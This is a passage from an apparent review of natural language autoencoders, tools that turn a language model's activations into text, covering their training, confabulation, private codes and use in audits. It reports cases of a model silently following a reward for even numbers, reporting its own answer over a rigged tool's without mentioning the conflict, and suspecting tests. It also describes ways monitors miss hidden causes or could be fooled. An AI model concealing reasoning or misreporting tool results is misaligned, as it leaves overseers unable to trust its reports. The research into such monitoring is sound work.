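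The reconstructor, however, can learn by ordinary regression, because its input is a finished text and its target is a known list of numbers. It is trained on the descriptions that the verbalizer has just written, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the target.

Left alone, the pair could drift into gibberish that only the reconstructor understands. In some early experiments without the warm start, the text did become garbled while the score kept rising. The verbalizer's training objective therefore includes a penalty:

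objective = reward − β × (divergence from the warm-started verbalizer)

The divergence measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word have moved since the warm start, and the constant β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it also preserves patterns from the warm start, such as short paragraphs with topic headings.

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting things the researchers already knew about the activations, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

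### How much comes from the warm start?

If the verbalizer mainly imitated Opus's guesses, the activation would add little to its descriptions. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by altering the guesses for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, they ended every guess with a sentence adapted from the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 12% of training. A sentence repeated in every description can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses some of the description's limited length.

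Another experiment deliberately used summaries that made false statements about the passages. The NLA trained on these summaries scored 0.33 after the warm start, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. By the end of training it had nearly caught up, with 0.68 against 0.70, even though almost all its statements were still false.

One likely reason is that the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the one about the last token, and it scored 0.67. So in this small model, a few words about the end of the text seem to account for most of the score. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description is correct.

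### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. Earlier work using a different method found the same kind of planning in Haiku 3.5.

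To test whether the apparent plan affected the output, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. The reconstructor turned both versions of the text into activations, and the difference between the two gave a direction for steering:

Δ = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

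new h = h + α|h| × Δ / |Δ|

Here h is the model's own activation at the line break, and α sets the size of the push relative to the length of h. Both rebuilt activations come from nearly the same text, so subtracting one from the other should cancel many of the reconstructor's errors. Simply replacing h with the activation rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

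When α was at least 0.5, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn an edit in English into a useful direction. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a direction built from "mouse" and "cheese" might make the model write about mice regardless of what the activation originally represented.

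Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit does not mention the output the researchers were looking for. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers took five descriptions of the activation at the last character of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average to the activation there. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than without the edit, and more often than when they added a random direction. All of its answers were still numbers.

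Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld argue that the evidence supports a weaker claim. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state that the researchers changed clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case. I think the weaker reading is safer. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

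### Two puzzles from an audit

The NLA was more useful when nobody knew what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka", the only plausible hint in the message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

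They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five such conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply, while other foreign languages almost never appeared, so a general tendency of the verbalizer to mention foreign languages can't explain the result.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the users as people whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the users' messages in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this. This case has the most convincing check in the study, because the faulty examples are evidence that doesn't depend on trusting NLAs. An activation oracle might have confirmed the idea, but nobody had a reason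 to ask it whether the model was treating the user as Russian.

In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and was returning to that answer instead of using the tool's. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

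They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it wrote the answer, the model drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The graph supports the claim that the model had computed the answer in advance. It does not show whether the model intended to deceive. The only evidence for that is where the word appeared in the descriptions.

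Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other means. In both of these cases, the NLA produced an explanation that nobody had proposed, and researchers then tested it with slower methods. Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested and to find hidden motives in a model trained to have them.

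### Could the two models share a private code?

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could come to use words in ways that no outside reader would understand. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the reconstruction score can't rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would now believe that the model was planning to write about a mouse instead of a rabbit. The same argument applies to any consistent exchange of one text for another.

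The proof shows that a private code is possible, but it doesn't show that real NLAs have one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by changing the wording of descriptions without changing their meaning. If the pair used a code based on word choice or order, the reconstructor should do much worse on the altered text. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French, and each change lowered the score only slightly. The drop did not grow during training.

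Two other changes did lower the score substantially: rewriting the description to make it coherent, and condensing it to two or three sentences. The drop may also have grown late in training. But both changes remove information, for example by deleting statements that contradict each other, so they should lower the score somewhat even if the description contains no code.

These tests would miss a code that survives paraphrase and translation. In the "mouse" example, a French description would say "souris", and a reconstructor that had learned to treat mice as rabbits might still recover the original. Denamganaï instead swapped descriptions between two NLAs, one for Gemma-3-12B and one for Qwen2.5-7B, so that each NLA's reconstructor read the other's descriptions. Each reconstructor had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included slightly altered versions. The score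 measured how much the right description helped compared with a description of another conversation, from 0% for no help to 100% for a perfect choice.

For Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor and the one trained with them did equally well, at about 18% each. For Gemma's, its own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than the outside one, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some private conventions. However, when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, Gemma's own reconstructor did 18 points worse than the outside one, and the study offers no explanation for the reversal. Private codes therefore do not seem to be a serious problem in current NLAs, but the evidence that they are absent is stronger for some models than for others.

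A pair could also get a good score if the verbalizer repeated the original text, since a copy of the target model would produce much the same activation when reading it. The NLAs do sometimes quote the input, but they can't reproduce all of it because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

### What happens with longer training

The writing gets steadily worse during training, as expected when the reward depends only on reconstruction. Part of the decline may come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' use of the logarithm of the error in the reward. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the descriptions were clearer at the same reconstruction score. The rate of false statements about the input stays roughly flat during training.

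The descriptions are also longer than they need to be. *NLA explanations can be shortened* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B trained with a small penalty for each token the verbalizer wrote. The mildest penalty reduced the number of tokens by 28% and hardly changed the reconstruction score. A penalty twice as large shortened the descriptions by about 40% in total and lowered the score by only 0.015. Under the harshest penalty, the verbalizer wrote little more than the last few words of the input, and sometimes nothing. Those words help the reconstructor a great deal, but they don't help an investigator, who already has the input.

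This difference between what helps the reconstructor and what helps an investigator may explain a finding by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All the test results improved in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal the period in which a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such details contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces them with details that contribute more.

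They also found that a standard NLA can miss information because it reads only one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. In the guessing game from the previous section, some secret words were easier to recover from an earlier layer, even though the NLA had never trained on activations from that layer. A version that read activations from 28 layers at once roughly matched or outperformed the standard one on nearly all of their tests.

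### What it costs

Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B raised the reconstruction score from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each. That is about 580 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning alone, about six times what the activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B needed, although the oracle trained on newer chips. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they trained on, so one NLA can serve several versions of a model.

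NLA training can also give an oracle a better starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers further on the LatentQA questions, and these oracles did better than one that began as a plain copy of Opus 4.6. But oracles first trained to reproduce the text before an activation were often about as good, and that training takes less compute. So an NLA is a compute-intensive way to build an oracle for anyone who already knows what to ask.

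Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that roughly the practical limit. In longer conversations, investigators have to choose which parts to read, and they can miss a thought that appears at only a few positions.

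Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations from up to 256 neighbouring positions and described the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. In the guessing game, the secret word shows up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so it became harder to recover as the window grew. When the target model had invented a record or a result, signs of the invention ran through the whole passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window became longer than the passage.

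## Are the descriptions true?

Some claims in a natural language autoencoder's description are about the text the target model was processing, and anyone with the text can check them. Others are about what the model believed or planned, and there is nothing to compare them with directly. Researchers have mostly measured the checkable claims, and many of these are confabulations, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rhyming experiment, for instance, the descriptions referred to a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

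### Themes, names and details

To study confabulation more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and judged whether the text supported them. For a passage about Korean history, a description might make claims about the theme (the passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty), an entity (it mentions a figure named Jungjong) or a detail (it contains a particular quotation). Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details.

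The false claims were usually close to the subject of the text. In the Korean example, the NLA reported a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. The passage was about Korean historical records but did not name that source.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred. The researchers produced a description for each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared in the earlier descriptions. Recurrence is evidence because the verbalizer writes each description separately, so it is unlikely to repeat a random invention. It is not proof, because neighbouring activations are similar and the verbalizer could make the same mistake on all of them.

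The share of false claims did not fall during training, even though training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, and true claims help it more than false ones do.

### Deleting or changing one claim

The researchers measured how much each claim helps by deleting one claim at a time from a description and rebuilding the activation from what was left:

importance of a claim = error without the claim − error with it

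On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor to check whether an individual claim is true.

For example, suppose a description makes three claims: the passage is about Korean history, it mentions King Jungjong, and it cites the Joseon annals. Only the first claim is true. Deleting it barely changes the error, because the other two already imply that the passage is about Korea. Deleting the claim about the king could increase the error, because his name also suggests a particular century and court politics, which the passage does discuss. The false claim about the king would then seem more important than the true claim about Korean history.

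In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed claims instead of deleting them, using 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The original descriptions allowed good reconstructions, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the match with an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect. But changing a specific claim made a noticeable difference only about 2% of the time (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject and hardly at all on the details.

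The 2% is a lower bound, because the method misses a lot. In a related control, when the activation did encode a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Still, there is reason to expect a low figure, because probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject. If most details are missing from the activation, the verbalizer has to leave them out or invent them, and it isn't trained to leave them out.

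### Useful and false at once

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately. They gave three jobs to a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and restricted what it could see in each:

- As the utility judge, it sees only the description and answers questions about the original text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it names a certain person.
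- As the support judge, it sees the description and the text, splits the description into claims, and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- As the writing judge, it sees only the description and counts faults such as unfinished sentences, repetition and statements that conflict.

The table shows the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for public models.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
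|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 76% |

From the same descriptions, the utility judge could also pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

One passage shows how both columns can be high. It explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, and they contradict one another. A judge could still learn from the description that the passage is about a person and ends by giving a real name. Two of the invented surnames also end in "-ell", as Grizzell does. Zhang and Turner suggest that false claims may follow patterns that the reconstructor can learn to interpret. If so, the "-ell" ending would help it reconstruct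 the activation even though the surname is wrong.

The figures of 76% to 93% are the share of claims that the text neither states nor implies. Some of these claims may still be true, because a correct claim about what the model was planning to write would also count as unsupported. The figures are therefore hard to compare with those for Opus 4.6, which cover only claims that can be checked against the text.

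Studies have also found different effects of training on accuracy. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with Anthropic's method, and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstruction score rose. The correlation between the score and an index of these two problems was between 0.78 and 0.96. Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the claims of their Qwen NLA on 1,000 texts, and found that the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. In the Claude models, however, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Model size may explain some of the difference, since the Claude models are presumably larger and the results in the table weakly suggest that NLAs for larger models confabulate somewhat less. But the studies also used different judges and different definitions of a claim, and nobody has yet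 applied the same test to both the open models and the Claude models.

The descriptions did become more informative during the same training. To measure this, Lek and colleagues paired nearly identical texts that give different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. They then compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when given the correct description and when given the other text's description. After the warm start, the correct description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between about three and eleven.

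### Four directions with an average of zero

Lek and colleagues argue that the reward is part of the problem. It depends on a single guess at the activation, and some useful information doesn't improve a single guess.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Without a description, the reconstructor might guess (1, 0). Its squared error is then 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the true direction, for an average of 2. Now suppose the description correctly states that the activation is horizontal, which rules out up and down. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0) again, the error is 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. No other guess does better. The general rule for vectors of length one is:

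lowest expected error = 2 − 2 × |average of the activations still possible|

A description that narrows the four directions to right or left eliminates half the possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it because the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise:

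noisy activation = a × activation + b × random noise, with a² + b² = 1

Suppose the true activation points right, but the noise has moved it to about halfway between right and up. Without the description, the best estimate is roughly (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves to about (1, 0). The error falls almost to zero, so the word "horizontal" now earns a reward.

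The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can copy the activation and doesn't need the description. With almost pure noise, it goes back to guessing the average. The description makes the most difference at noise levels in between. Lek and colleagues show that this sum is related to a lower bound on how probable the actual activation is, given the description. In the example, the correct description gets a reward about log 2 higher than an uninformative one, which is the expected gain from halving the number of possibilities.

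They trained NLAs for the same three models both ways.

| Target model and training | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80% | 84% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80% | 72% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 84% | 78% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 84% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 78% | 81% | 1.50 |
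| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78% | 73% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, although it was slightly worse at predicting whether the Qwen and Apertus models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Its rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below the level after the warm start, while standard training raised the rate by up to 11 percentage points.

This is an improvement, but well over half the claims still lack support. The example with four directions shows why the new reward can credit information that the old one does not, but it doesn't show why the verbalizer should invent less. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs may account for some of the effect.

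### What a reconstruction score cannot certify

A better reward of this kind would still measure how well a description identifies an activation, so Denamganaï's proof about private codes applies to it too. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and s any reversible exchange of one text for another, such as swapping "mouse" and "rabbit". If the verbalizer applies s to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it, the rebuilt activation stays the same:

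R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Because s could replace each true claim with a plausible false one, some pair of models could pass any score threshold even though their descriptions were misleading.

The proof does not establish whether, among the pairs that training produces, those with higher scores give truer descriptions. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Zhang and Turner's NLA that started from false summaries scored nearly as high as their normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims were true, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The NLA for Opus 4.6 scored lower than both, at 0.61, but far more of its claims were true.

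Dingeto also found private codes in practice, though only in a toy setting. The target models processed stories and marketplace scenes generated from a template, so the true content was always known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For items with such wording, changing it affected the original reconstructor 53% to 89% of the time, but affected a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer only 8% to 23% of the time. Changing true claims affected both reconstructors, so the second was not simply worse.

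### Picking the true account from a line-up

The line-ups that Denamganaï used to look for private codes also test whether someone could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. The experiment used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model, instead of a reconstructor, then read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose an account.

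The score is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Some line-ups give the answer away, for instance because all the rivals have an odd phrase in common, so the gain is measured from a floor, the score with the description of a different conversation:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. With Gemma's, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation instead, the gain was almost 100%, though it fell to 92% for Qwen when the true account was reworded. Other methods of reading activations did no better than NLAs. The logit lens gave a gain of at most 7%, and an activation oracle for Gemma gave 19%, although Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text."

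The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. When the competing descriptions were true accounts of other conversations, the judge's score with Qwen's descriptions rose from 0.615 to 0.857. Denamganaï cites a similar result from Chalnev, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

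The comparison with the conversation is somewhat unfair because a judge with access to the conversation also helped to select the rivals, leaving few that would have misled such a judge. But even a small model that only checks whether one text implies another had a gain of 63% from the conversation. A more serious limitation is that a single activation may not contain the details that separate the accounts. A linear probe on the same activations had a gain of only 17%, or 5% when the true account was reworded. The verbalizer may be losing the details or may never have had them, but in either case its descriptions are a poor source for the specifics of a conversation.

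### A hint that the descriptions leave out

Investigators can find out what a conversation was about by reading it, without an NLA. Denamganaï's other experiment tests whether a hint caused the model's choice, which is closer to what investigators want to know because the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Each prompt contained one of four hints, such as a professor's opinion or code that appeared to reveal the accepted answer. In some prompts, the hint pointed to an option the model had not chosen without it, and the model switched to that option. In others, the same hint pointed to the option the model had chosen without it. Both kinds of prompt have a hint that names a letter, followed by that letter, so only the model's answer without the hint distinguishes them.

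The activation just before the answer did contain this information. A linear probe gave a higher value to a randomly chosen switch than to a randomly chosen case without one 72 to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. None of the NLAs' descriptions of the same activations mentioned a hint, across 465 cases for Qwen and 630 for Gemma. Monitors that read these descriptions had gains of at most 8%, and monitors that read the output of the logit lens or the oracle instead had gains of at most 5%.

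Denamganaï also had to rule out a shortcut in this test. Hints that change the model's answer always point to a wrong option, while the model's own choice is usually right, so a judge that knows the subject could guess that a hint was responsible whenever the answer is wrong. The gains were just as low on a subset in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the NLA had to describe the whole activation in a few sentences. Denamganaï also chose the position where the probe did best on Qwen, and descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the descriptions that mentioned the reward came from the end of the code in the prompt, not from the answer. The oracle might also have done better with a question about the hint. NLAs may therefore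 still be able to detect hints, but the result shows that an activation can contain a fact that none of its descriptions mention. An investigator who read only these descriptions would have had no reason to suspect a hint.

### Training the target model to be readable

All these methods leave the target model unchanged and try to read it better. Dingeto first tried two repairs. One rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. This led the verbalizer to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised the reward without making the reconstruction depend on more of the individual claims. The other repair, which trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions, was worse. It removed information that probes could previously read, because the easiest way to make an activation match a lossy copy is to drop whatever the copy lacks.

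Dingeto's proposal, called RECAP, is to choose in advance what should be readable and train the target model to keep it that way. Small linear probes train along with the model, and their errors count towards its loss:

loss = error in predicting text + w × error of the probes in predicting the chosen content

The constant w sets how much the probes matter. The probes' answers come from the text, for example whether a given word occurred recently, so the model can't satisfy them by discarding information. Since the model might adapt to these probes, Dingeto measured success with new ones.

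In the template stories, this made new NLAs describe the chosen content correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, new probes detected 64 chosen words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, up from about 0.77 to 0.80, and the model's text prediction was not measurably worse. But when a new NLA named words from the text, it was right only 44% to 46% of the time, though this was far better than the 6% for an ordinary version of the model.

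Dingeto concludes that the probe should be used to check the NLA. On the RECAP model, a probe ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. In a test of deliberate deception, an adversary replaced a true word in a description with a false one, chosen to lower the reconstruction score as little as possible. This hid about 87% of the drop in that score that a false word usually causes. The probe on the RECAP model still detected the false words, with a score of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

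The RECAP model had no advantage on words outside the chosen set. Choosing 512 words instead of 64 made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, and the protection wore off within a few hundred steps of further training without the probes. These limits could be acceptable to a company that wants to monitor a short list of concepts. But the method does little for an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for, and such investigations were the main reason to use an NLA. Also, if a probe can already read the chosen content, the NLA's description of it adds little.

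### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld give a philosophical account of why reconstruction is the wrong test. A sentence can identify something without explaining it, just as a nickname can pick out the right person without describing them accurately. A reconstructor can therefore recover an activation from a sentence that identifies it but wrongly describes what it does inside the model.

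Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and researchers thought it had first worked out "Texas". They suppressed the feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the experiment would probably have exposed it. Šekrst and Geld consider this the best available standard because the check doesn't depend on the explanation. An NLA lacks this independence because its verbalizer and reconstructor train together, and one is used to grade the other. They concede that the better standard takes a lot of work for each prompt, and that its features come from a substitute network trained to imitate the original.

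The same issue arises for claims about beliefs, which matter most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They could not observe the belief, so they changed things that should affect it. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, increased when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to decrease when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions follow something connected with testing, but Šekrst and Geld reply that it need not be a belief. An activation that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to all three changes the same way. The descriptions also missed clear cases. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions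 of the neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion.

People disagree about how far to trust claims like these when so many of the checkable ones are false. Blank and colleagues, whose benchmark Denamganaï discusses, found that almost every NLA description contained something the context contradicted, and concluded that the uncheckable claims deserve little confidence. That is a sensible starting point but may be too harsh on broad claims. A verbalizer that invents surnames because the activation doesn't contain them could still be right about whether the model is suspicious, if the activation strongly represents suspicion.

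Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and defend NLAs as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. They also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may guess yes, while an NLA is given no question that could suggest the idea. The faulty training data behind the unexpected Russian replies was real, even if most of the details in the descriptions were wrong.

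This defence works when someone carries out an independent check, although a method that needs less compute might have suggested the same hypothesis. It doesn't work when the description is the only evidence, as it was for the claim that Opus recognised its report of the tool's result as deceptive. It also doesn't cover what the descriptions leave out. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. That inference could be wrong, because in the hint experiment the activation contained the cause of the model's answer but none of the descriptions mentioned it.

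## Do the descriptions say more than the text already shows?

A description can be true but unhelpful, because an investigator usually has the text that the target model processed. For example, an investigator can tell that a passage about the Joseon dynasty concerns Korean history without using a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Tools that read activations are worth using only if they supply privileged information, which is information about a model that is available from its activations but not from its input and output.

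It is hard to tell whether a reader found information in the activation that the text doesn't contain. Suppose a text mentions a woman named Alice but not her country, and the target model learned during training that she comes from Peru. A reader that answers "Peru" may have found the country in the activation, which would be privileged information. Or it may have found only her name there and supplied the country from its own weights. Most readers start as copies of the target model, so they have learned the same facts and could give the same answer either way.

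Whether information counts as privileged also depends on what the observer can do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that in one experiment, the model had privileged access compared with an observer who sees a single context, but not with one who can sample the model's choices. Similarly, an activation may reveal something that is missing from one transcript but would show up if the prompt were rerun thirty times.

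### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li et al., 2026) compares readers with a model that had only the text. The researchers tested the same six kinds of fact as the LatentQA researchers, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and used Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader. The trained reader received activations and a question, as in LatentQA. The control, an ordinary copy of Llama, received the original text followed by the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

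| Fact | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, the activations gave the trained reader no advantage. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only control scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the trained reader and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes scored lowest even though it inserts the activation at each of the copy's layers in turn and gets credit if any resulting answer is right.

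The trained reader did significantly better than the text-only control on the two questions about athletes. But it had also been trained to answer briefly, and a wordy response can run past 20 tokens before it answers the question. This difference in brevity could account for a gap of 7 or 8 percentage points.

A high score on these questions therefore shows only that the activations still contain the input. Any test of a reader needs a baseline score from a model that gets the text and the question but not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track NLA training, and they use those tests only to compare one NLA with another.

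### Rebuilding the text first

The tie would mean less if the text were hard to recover from the activations, because a reader receives activations rather than text. To check this, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which received no activations.

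With activations from every position, this procedure averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact, the same as the trained reader. With a single activation, the reconstructions were rougher and the best average was about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But when Patchscopes was also limited to one layer for reading the activation and one for inserting it, its average fell to about 0.10.

This shows that trained readers could work by rebuilding the text, not that they do. A reader's success is therefore evidence of privileged information only if the reader outperforms a model that works from reconstructed text. The comparison matters most when researchers hide part of the input from the reader. In one LatentQA test, the reader identified a secret persona using only the activations at the user's message, but an investigator who has the whole prompt can read the persona instruction there.

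### Facts that only one model knows

The clearest way to separate the reader's knowledge from the target's is to teach the target facts that the reader doesn't know. Millicent Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country, a sport, a board game and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. They trained the target model, but not the reader, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. In one version of the dataset, the details fitted each person's name, so guessing from the name could work well. Another version shuffled the details among the people, and a third used made-up names and details. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six details.

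| Version | Text alone | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
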